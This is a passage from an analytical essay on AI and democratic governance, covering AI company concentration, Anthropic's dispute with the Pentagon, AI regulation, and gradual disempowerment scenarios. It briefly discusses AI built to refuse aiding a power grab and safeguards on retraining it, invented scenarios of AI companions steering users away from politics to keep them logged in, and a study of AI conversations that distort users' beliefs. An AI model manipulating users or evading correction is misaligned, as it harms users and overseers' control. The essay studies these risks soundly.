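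An AI designed to resist a power grab would be less dangerous if it could only refuse to help, and not act against the government on its own judgment. Its makers could then still retrain it to correct its mistakes, but a ruler might use retraining to remove its objections. To guard against this, the law could require parliament and a court to approve any retraining, followed by a week's wait. A week should give parliament time to respond. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it.

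## Can elected governments restrain the firms that own the strongest AI?

A parliament can require safeguards like these only if AI companies have to obey it. Competition normally helps restrain companies. Market economies have stayed divided among many firms partly because no single organisation knew enough to run everything, and AI may be changing that.

### Hayek's argument and what AI does to it

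In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on facts that no single person could collect. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, and an estate agent knows which houses have just come up for sale. Such facts soon go out of date, and statistics can't capture them because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place or quality. Many decisions therefore have to be left to the "man on the spot".

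That person also needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and can learn enough of it from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its buyers use less of it, although hardly any of them have heard of the mine. Hayek described monopoly as a halfway house between competition and central planning, one "which few like when they see it". His argument also matters politically, because if an economy works best when many people own and run businesses, a government that wants to control it has to control all of them.

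Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI could remove two obstacles to central control. It can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads, and it can process far more of it than a head office could. They illustrate this with a model that fits a chain of N cafés. Managers who own their cafés work harder at learning local tastes, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with head office. If only the managers can hold that knowledge, local ownership is better, as Hayek thought. If AI can pass it to head office, and head office can coordinate K cafés at once, central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

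λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

When head office coordinates a café with the others, extra effort there produces λ (lambda) times as much. Without head office, a manager could get a fraction α (alpha) of the return on that effort. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can coordinate only ten cafés, λ has to be above 12 for central ownership to be worthwhile. The threshold falls to 2.4 if it can coordinate 50, and to 1.2 if it can coordinate all 100. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés head office can coordinate, so it can make central ownership worthwhile even if nothing about the cafés has changed.

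Something like this happened in shops long before modern AI. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and staff at headquarters came to decide what each one stocked. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter by 2017. Computers were only one cause, since big chains also gained from cheap imports and bulk buying.

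Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also spread knowledge from head offices to local owners. A café owner who could get a head office's advice on marketing and supply chains from AI might not need a franchise. Goldfarb points to Shopify and Amazon's marketplace, which give millions of small sellers tools that only large firms used to have. But those sellers still depend on the platform. American regulators sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it punished sellers who offered lower prices elsewhere. A café owner who relied on AI instead of a franchise could likewise end up depending on an AI company.

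In a 2023 column reprinted by the Khaleej Times, Acemoglu argued that even if Hayek was right that no AI could absorb all dispersed knowledge, the companies building AI are themselves centralising information. A reader commented on the Cosmos Institute's blog that an economy can become far more centralised than today's without anyone planning all of it. Hayek also wrote that only individuals know how much their various aims matter to them. Even a central planner with perfect data would have to decide whose aims came first, which is not only a question of efficiency.

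### How many companies will own the best AI?

Goldfarb's hopeful case requires several competing AI models, but the cost of computing makes it hard for new companies to compete. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few newcomers can raise such sums. Data also favours big companies, because those with more users have more examples of what people ask for and where their AI goes wrong.

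AI that does AI research could matter more than either. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Faster progress widens the gap in ability between two companies even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. If AI doubles in ability every year, a company with a six-month lead has AI about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. If automated research raises that to a tenfold improvement every year, the same lead makes its AI about 3.2 times as good.

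Other forces spread AI more widely. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy that the developer can't switch off. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones. AI as good as the original ChatGPT also became about 280 times cheaper to use between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025. The leading companies are close rivals too. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

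These forces could weaken. Developers can choose not to publish a model's weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max in November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. An accountant can also manage with a model that is some months behind, but a bank defending itself against the latest hacking tools may not be able to.

### Carvalho's black hole

Carvalho describes what could happen if the leading companies keep their advantage. In this scenario, the American government, worried about China, exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy, copyright and privacy so that they can build faster. It then helps fund the companies, protects their secrets and limits competition so that money goes to whichever one might reach AGI first. Carvalho calls this partnership the "AI complex".

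Government backing lets these companies borrow cheaply, so they buy power stations, chipmakers and the firms that sell AI products. Other businesses join them to get lighter regulation. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it absorbs more and more of the economy.

AI companies could also take other firms' profits without buying the firms. Suppose a firm pays its staff $10 million a year, dismisses them, and buys AI that does the work for $2 million. Rehiring staff would cost $10 million in wages plus, say, $4 million for recruitment and training. A sole supplier could therefore charge almost $14 million the next year, more than the staff had cost. If a rival sells similar AI for $2 million and switching costs $500,000, the first supplier can't charge more than about $2.5 million. AI companies could therefore take other firms' profits this way only if the leading suppliers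 colluded or there were only one.

Access to AI could also become a weapon. An AI company could stop a foreign country's office work by withdrawing the AI that does it. It could also quietly give a disfavoured customer a worse version, which would be hard to prove. Carvalho wants other democracies to develop their own AI systems. Open-weight models are a cheaper way to start, because a country that already has a copy and the computers to run it can keep using it whatever the developer decides. The country could still fall behind if the next version stays closed.

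Part of the scenario Carvalho wrote in January 2025 now looks less likely. The American government has tried to keep Anthropic out of military work rather than merge with it.

### What each side can threaten

| Means of pressure | How it works | What weakens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' expertise | Officials rely on companies to explain and test AI | Government laboratories and independent evaluators |
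| Companies' money | Donations and lobbying make strict laws costly to support | Opposing donors, and voters who care about the issue |
| Companies' control of access | A company can raise prices, refuse service or build abroad | Rival suppliers and open-weight models |
| Law | Parliament can ban, fine or break up | Slow procedure and loopholes |
| Procurement | A government can take its contracts elsewhere | A shortage of equally good suppliers |
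| Permits | Data centres need land, power and grid connections | Other places that want the investment |
| Export controls | A government can deny chips to foreign companies | Smuggling and foreign chipmakers |
| Force | Police or troops can take over a data centre | Courts, and staff who refuse to run it |

On paper, states look much stronger than AI companies. Only states can arrest people, and data centres are large, fixed in place and easy to cut off from the grid. But these powers restrain companies only if politicians want to use them, which is why companies spend money on politics. A political committee called Leading the Future raised more than $100 million for the 2026 American elections, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes strict state laws on AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI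 safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

Wealthy interests don't always get their way, and their influence is hard to separate from other causes. New York's legislature passed Bores's bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law allows only $1 million. Companies had lobbied against the bill, but the governor also wanted it to resemble California's law. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that American policy followed the wishes of the rich and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Later researchers pointed out that the rich and the middle class agree on most policies, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. AI could be an exception if its owners and its users want different things.

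### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and it refused. In March he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. OpenAI had already announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

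Hegseth had used two separate laws, and the courts disagreed about them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

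In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority's reason was that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work that the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

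The Pentagon has a democratic argument. Voters elected the president, not Anthropic, so it is odd for a supplier to decide which lawful operations an army may carry out. An army also can't rely on software that might stop working mid-operation because its maker disapproves.

But a defence secretary is only one part of an elected government, and Congress had not decided whether the government should use AI to watch Americans on a large scale. "Any lawful use" includes any surveillance that existing laws don't forbid, and legislators wrote most of those laws when surveillance needed a lot of staff. Anthropic's refusal resembled that of the South Korean colonel who wouldn't clear the helicopters. It was also a fragile protection, because the company could change its terms or the Pentagon could buy from a supplier with fewer restrictions. A law against mass surveillance by AI would bind every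 supplier and every defence secretary, and voters could change it.

In the dispute, the government could badly hurt a leading AI company but couldn't make it give in. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon could carry out its threat more easily because it had other suppliers. Competition between AI companies therefore protects the public from a greedy supplier, but it also makes a principled one easier to replace.

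### Who controls Anthropic?

If companies are going to make such decisions, it matters who runs them. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. The filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Wise's *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) explains that a company to which the seven co-founders belong will own a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes. That company could therefore outvote all other shareholders combined.

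A Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders' share, chooses most of Anthropic's board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Lichtenberg reports that the trustees may not hold the company's stock directly, and that the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can do so without losing control.

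This arrangement does much more to protect Anthropic from investors who would put profit before safety than to protect the public from Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks to him like a body for good corporate governance with little focus on AI safety. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests as well as the shareholders'. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty.

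A board with full legal power can still fail to restrain a company. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The employees had more power than the board because the company needed them. If AI takes over most of the employees' work, a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive, but the chief executive would also find it easier to ignore the staff.

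### What the public wants and what the law requires

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of Americans held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

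Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, shares Lazar and Pascal's complaint that no electorate agreed to the pursuit of AGI, and predicts that none would vote to build machines meant to replace its own labour. The polls support the demand for a slower pace more strongly than this prediction. People who think AI is moving too fast might still want the medicines it could produce, or fear that China would continue if their own country stopped.

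The laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish information and report accidents.

| Law | When it applies | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers began in August 2026 | Lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
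| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Requires safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Makes similar demands and adds yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The EU has the strongest powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that would be about $1.5 billion. New York's maximum for a first violation is about $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first American state to require audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

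None of the three state laws limits how fast AI can advance. Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further and outlaw superintelligence. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

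### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Some AI companies say they want stricter rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to stop risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

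Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for newcomers to compete. Suppose an assessment costs $20 million. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 40% for one with revenue of $50 million. New York addresses this by applying its rules only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which $20 million is less than 4%.

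The charge is weaker against the proposed wait, which would first restrict whichever company had the strongest AI. It is stronger against rules that let officials stop training, if those officials come from the leading companies or depend on them for information. A sensible response is to check whether a small competitor could meet each rule's requirements and whether the leading companies would lose anything under it, since these matter more than Amodei's motives.

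Anthropic already lets outside evaluators work inside the company, but Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company won't slow down on its own. Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That is reasonable for a company with close rivals, but it is also a good argument for a law, because if every company takes the same position, none will slow down.

### Three ways to restrain companies without creating a tyrant

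Competition policy is the least intrusive option. Carvalho recalls that American antitrust law began as a defence of democracy. Senator John Sherman argued in 1890 that Americans who wouldn't accept a political king "should not endure a king over the production" and sale of necessities. From the 1970s, courts and regulators mainly asked whether a merger harmed consumers, a test that would miss much of what Carvalho fears.

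The standard measure of market concentration adds up the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies have 25% each, the total is 2,500. If two of them merge, the total rises to 3,750 and a regulator would probably object. But if one of the four buys a power company, the measure doesn't change in either market, even though the buyer now controls its rivals' electricity.

Carvalho also suggests tracing chains of ownership. Suppose an investor pays $51 billion for 51% of a $100 billion company. That company buys 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls 111 companies whose values add up to $300 billion.

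More competition leaves companies less time for safety, because they are in a closer race. Enforcing competition also gives officials discretion over mergers, and a president could approve them for loyal companies and block them for critics.

Public ownership would take the decisions away from private shareholders. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to giving governments a say. In the United States, a 1946 law gave a civilian commission ownership of nearly all the country's nuclear materials and plants. But the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it, which was partly why Congress split it up in 1974. In 1954 it had also withdrawn Oppenheimer's security clearance after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and there was no private nuclear industry where he could carry on his work. Similarly,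 if the government had owned the only advanced AI, it wouldn't have had to argue with Anthropic about surveillance.

Amodei has suggested sharing control among countries. When CBS asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he said that one government could abuse it as easily as one company, and that he preferred "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments. Lovely objects that Amodei himself thinks this would take years but expects extremely powerful AI much sooner. Joint control would make it harder for one president to misuse AI, but it would also mean that no single country's voters could remove the people in charge.

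Licensing leaves companies in private hands but requires them to get the government's permission to train or release the strongest AI. A government can abuse that power, as the history of American broadcasting shows. During the Watergate investigation, Richard Nixon told aides that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licences, and allies of his challenged two of them. The newspaper kept its licences, but its share price fell sharply. A government could similarly threaten the licence of an AI company that refused to help with surveillance.

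A carefully drafted law would reduce the danger. It could list the only grounds for refusing a licence, require the regulator to publish its reasons, and let a court overturn a refusal quickly. It could also bar officials from making a licence depend on how a company answers political questions or whether it accepts military work.

Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils, because AI will make expertise less scarce and independence more valuable. A licensing board could also include members chosen by lot for a single term. They would not have to fund campaigns or please a minister, but they would need technical advice, and most of the people qualified to give it have worked for the companies.

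## Could democracy lose its substance without being overthrown?

A government can keep every legal power over AI companies but no longer decide anything important. British monarchs are in a similar position. They can still legally refuse to approve a law, but none has since Queen Anne in 1708, and His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects taxes that the king has no say in spending. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who once owned everything became figureheads. Violence was part of the answer, since Parliament's side had executed one king and driven out another by 1708.

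*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper Duvenaud co-wrote, argues that citizens could become figureheads without violence or anyone seizing power. People would lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaced them in many small steps.

### How the losses would spread

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but don't do so automatically. People control these systems explicitly, for example by voting, and implicitly, because the systems need them. If a ministry plans something cruel, some of its clerks will stall, leak or resign, even if no voter has heard of the plan. Implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

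AI that did the clerks' work would remove this implicit control. Explicit control would then weaken too, because there would be fewer insiders to tell voters what was going on. AI would also make institutions better at the harmful things they already do. For example, a social media company that profits from keeping people scrolling would get better at keeping them scrolling.

Each loss makes the others worse. Firms that grow rich from AI can pay for lobbying, and the laws they win help them automate more. Culture shapes what people want from both markets and governments. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural losses are the hardest to resist. People notice when they lose their jobs, but when their tastes and values drift, they may just feel that they have changed their minds.

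Cultures that harm their own members have also tended to die out. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have about three. If machines did all the work, a society could adopt ideas that left its people passive or helpless and be no poorer for it.

A simple calculation shows how much these links matter. Suppose people start with full influence over the economy, the state and culture, and lose 5 percentage points of it in each area between one election and the next. Suppose also that their influence in each area falls by another 0.3 points over the same period for every point they have already lost, on average, in the other two.

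| After this many elections | Influence left without links | Influence left with links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 89% |
| 4 | 80% | 69% |
| 6 | 70% | 36% |
| 8 | 60% | 0% |

Suppose too that voters, once they try, can win back 10 points in each area per election. If they start after the second election, they recover, because the next loss would be only about 8 points. If they start after the third, the next loss is 11 points and they keep falling behind. These numbers are invented, but they show how voters can run out of time to reverse even a slow decline.

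### Five elections in an invented country

Imagine a country of nine million people that votes every four years and never breaks its own laws.

In 2028 the opposition wins the election and raises child benefit, as it promised. AI processes tax returns and benefit claims, and an official signs each decision. The country passes the survival test at all three levels: its institutions formally exist, citizens can remove and refuse their rulers, and their choices change what happens.

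In one possible scenario, the government elected in 2032 cuts office jobs in the civil service, and the remaining staff go on strike. Ten years earlier, the strike would have stopped pension payments. Now AI makes the payments on time, and the strikers return to work after three weeks without winning any concessions. Citizens have begun to lose the power to resist the government by refusing to work, although nurses and bus drivers still have it.

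In one scenario, voters in 2036 elect a party that has promised to break up the main AI supplier. The treasury's AI forecasts that the breakup would cut national income by 4%. The economists who could have checked the forecast have retired, so ministers consult a second AI, which was trained on much the same data and produces a similar forecast. They drop the breakup and settle for a voluntary code. There is little protest, because most citizens now discuss politics mainly with AI companions, which have learned to steer away from the subject because it makes people log off.

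In the 2040 scenario, the other party wins, gets the same AI advice as its predecessor on almost everything, and follows it. Democracy has failed at the level of effect, because different votes no longer lead to different policies. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical outcome, in which elections continue and representatives approve whatever the algorithms recommend. In the 2040 scenario, machines have also replaced most drivers, police officers and soldiers, so citizens can put almost no pressure on the government by refusing to work.

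Citizens can still vote out ministers, who leave office peacefully, but they can't vote out the suppliers and AI systems whose recommendations the ministers approve. Democracy has therefore also failed at the level of removal and refusal.

In 2044, a party could win an election by promising to bring back human officials, then drop the plan because hardly anyone under 45 has run a tax office and training enough people would take ten years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. This country would be close to that point, even though its constitution was intact.

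### What has to be true

Democracy could lose its substance without being overthrown only if AI outcompetes people in nearly every role, including checking AI. In the 2036 scenario, a few good economists in the treasury could have changed the outcome. No model met the standard for an employee in Epoch's tests, which suggests that people are still needed for such work for now.

The argument also depends on competition putting organisations that keep human workers at a disadvantage. A supermarket with a 2% profit margin can't afford human checks that add 3% to its costs unless its rivals have to make them too. But a tax office has no rivals, so it can keep human officials for as long as voters will pay for them. States face competitive pressure from foreign armies and from companies that can invest elsewhere. The premise therefore holds well for firms and armies but poorly for courts and benefit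 offices, where citizens' rights depend most on human officials.

Finally, the scenario requires voters to fail to act together in time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios explain too little about the social processes they rely on, and the invented country is open to this objection. Its voters accept a broken promise in 2036 with little protest, whereas real voters have voted out governments for less. Most Americans already say that AI is developing too fast. They haven't yet secured a law to slow it down, but they have had only a few years to try.

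### Would AI advisers warn people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also worked on AI-enabled coups, makes the most detailed criticism. He finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because people will still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. He also argues that owners will decide what culture to pay for, and that people who choose badly will visibly do worse, so others won't copy them.

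Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if AI were aligned, because truthful superintelligent assistants would warn them and they would have strong reasons to prevent it. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

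This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity will lose control, but it does little to reassure supporters of democracy. Davidson accepts that markets and competition could disempower nearly everyone except a small elite, even if the elite never tried to take power. Citizens of the invented country would be no better off if a few dozen shareholders were in charge than if no human were.

Kulveit has replied that AI in government will probably serve the institution rather than the person nominally at its head. AI that served a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. He also thinks consumers are a weak check on culture, because culture shapes their tastes.

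Music offers some early evidence on this point. The streaming service Deezer reported in November 2025 that AI had generated about a third of the tracks uploaded each day, but that they accounted for only about 0.5% of listening. Davidson would predict this result, but listeners may not be avoiding AI music deliberately, since 97% of people in a survey for Deezer couldn't tell AI tracks from human ones.

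Even if advisers give honest warnings, people may not be able to act on them. Governments have had official scientific reports on climate change since 1990, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60%. Warnings about the ozone layer did lead to action. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made these chemicals, and industry could replace them.

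Davidson expects cooperation on AI to be more like cooperation on ozone than on fossil fuels, because few countries and companies lead the field and AI could help them negotiate. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to a different critic of the paper, wrote that the main question is how much cooperation would cost. Slowing down AI looks expensive, as giving up fossil fuels did, but a country can keep human judges and a few hundred independent economists cheaply and without other countries' agreement.

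People also have to want an honest adviser. Davidson, briefly arguing the other side, imagines most people choosing AI that plays down long-term risks, then refusing to believe that a rival AI is more truthful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the AI might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than the others. A company that trained its AI to please users could easily make the problem worse.

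Davidson would leave much of the problem until it starts to appear, when people will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) think people should prepare now. Waiting makes sense for laws that depend on what future AI is like, but it works poorly for preserving skills, because an office that has lost its experienced staff can't quickly replace them.

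### Why institutions may set the pace

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also changed the world. They expect slow change because inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to adopt the product are separate steps, and each can happen only so fast. Organisations then have to change how they work.

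Factories took about forty years to get most of their power from electricity. Early adopters swapped a steam engine for one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when owners put a small motor in each machine and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

Products also have to learn from use in the real world. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself, with Waymo's driverless cars, which still didn't take passengers on freeways after twenty years of development. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025.

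Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stress that a long chain of events lies between an AI's capabilities and its effects, so society can intervene at many points. If they are right, AI will not outcompete people at supervising AI, and voters will have decades to act.

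AI has improved a lot since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who want to preserve every existing institution as it is. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform.

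The view that AI will take decades to spread is weaker for politics, because advice spreads more easily than driverless cars. An official can paste a briefing into a chatbot today without a road test, a new building or a change in the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts slow change. Extra decades help only if citizens use them to respond, and a slow loss of democratic control is harder to notice than a sudden one.

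### How fast has AI spread?

Supporters of both views can cite the same American survey. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found that nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024, and that it had spread through workplaces as fast as the personal computer. But only 9% of workers used it every working day, and it assisted 1% to 5% of all working hours.

In a presentation, Narayanan used a slightly lower estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% of hours. If AI makes those hours a quarter more productive, output per worker rises by less than 1%. A follow-up survey in August 2025 found that about 55% of people used AI and that 5.7% of working hours were spent using it. Both shares were growing quickly, though the second was still small.

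Forecasts can't settle whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI will add only about 1.5% to American output by 2035, but this estimate assumes that it will spread that way.

Averages also hide how unevenly AI is used across different kinds of work. Anthropic's AI writes most of the company's code, while many restaurants hardly use AI. AI assistance with 5% of a country's working hours would matter little to democracy if those hours were spent on marketing copy, but a great deal if they were spent on drafting laws and briefing ministers.

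### Signs of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking the share of popular culture that AI produces and the complexity of new laws, since people can't influence laws they can't understand. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes measuring how many actions AI starts and how often people override them.

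There is little data of this kind yet. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies, in which employees were moving into supervisory roles. This fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the early years of the invented country, when officials still signed every decision. The study did not measure any wider loss of influence.

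Override rates are hard to interpret on their own, because officials who rarely overrule a program, like the clerks in Poland's job centres, may agree with it or may have stopped checking. Planting errors would show which. In 2015, undercover testers got fake weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure that counting confiscated items would not have revealed. A benefits office could likewise add 100 wrong decisions a month to its officials' files and correct them before they reached a claimant. Catching 90 would show that the officials were still making the decisions, while catching only five would show that they were just signing them.

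Parliaments could use a similar test. After each change of government, an independent office could list the winning party's main promises, record which ones ministers dropped on the advice of AI, and have economists who had not used the same AI check that advice. In the invented country, this would have given warning of the problem in 2036, when retired economists were still available to check the advice.

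## If AI judged better than people, should it govern?

Suppose independent economists checked the treasury's AI for twenty years and found that it was nearly always right, while ministers who overruled it were usually wrong. Voters might then wonder why they still elected ministers, and the answer depends on why democracy is valuable.

The instrumental defence of democracy is that it produces better decisions than other systems. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has suffered a major famine, and defenders also cite Condorcet's jury theorem. The intrinsic defence is that democracy is the fair way for equals to settle their disputes. If a village has to choose between a library and a swimming pool, a vote gives every villager's opinion the same weight. One villager with excellent judgment might choose better alone, but the others could still object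 to having no say.

If AI judged better than people, that would threaten only the instrumental defence of democracy, and only part of it. Sen's argument is about rulers' motives as well as their knowledge. During China's famine of 1959 to 1961, local officials exaggerated the harvest and the government kept taking grain while tens of millions starved. Better forecasts would have helped, but a free press and elections also give rulers a reason to care whether people are hungry. An AI ruler would need a lasting reason to care as well as accurate forecasts.

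Governments can also get much of the benefit of AI's judgment by taking its advice. Suppose ministers alone are right 60% of the time and AI is right 95% of the time. If ministers follow the AI in nine cases out of ten, and are right 60% of the time in the rest, they are right 91.5% of the time overall. Giving the AI the final decision would add only 3.5 percentage points.

### Rule by the knowledgeable

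The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He compares voters with jurors, since a defendant could fairly object if a jury convicted him without listening to the evidence. Voters also impose decisions on people who can't easily escape them, and many voters know very little about politics. In a 2016 survey, only about a quarter of Americans could name the three branches of government.

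One of Brennan's schemes lets everyone vote but adjusts the result. Voters also take a quiz on basic political facts and give details such as their age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the quiz. Suppose 55% vote for a tariff in a country where 60% of voters are rural. Among those who pass the quiz, 40% of rural voters and 60% of urban voters support it. The adjusted result is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 60% = 48%, so the tariff fails.

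Whoever writes a test of voters' knowledge can rig it, and the people who pass may favour their own class. Southern American states used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress intervened in 1965. An AI that knew more than any expert and had no interests of its own would be a better candidate for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, than any group of people.

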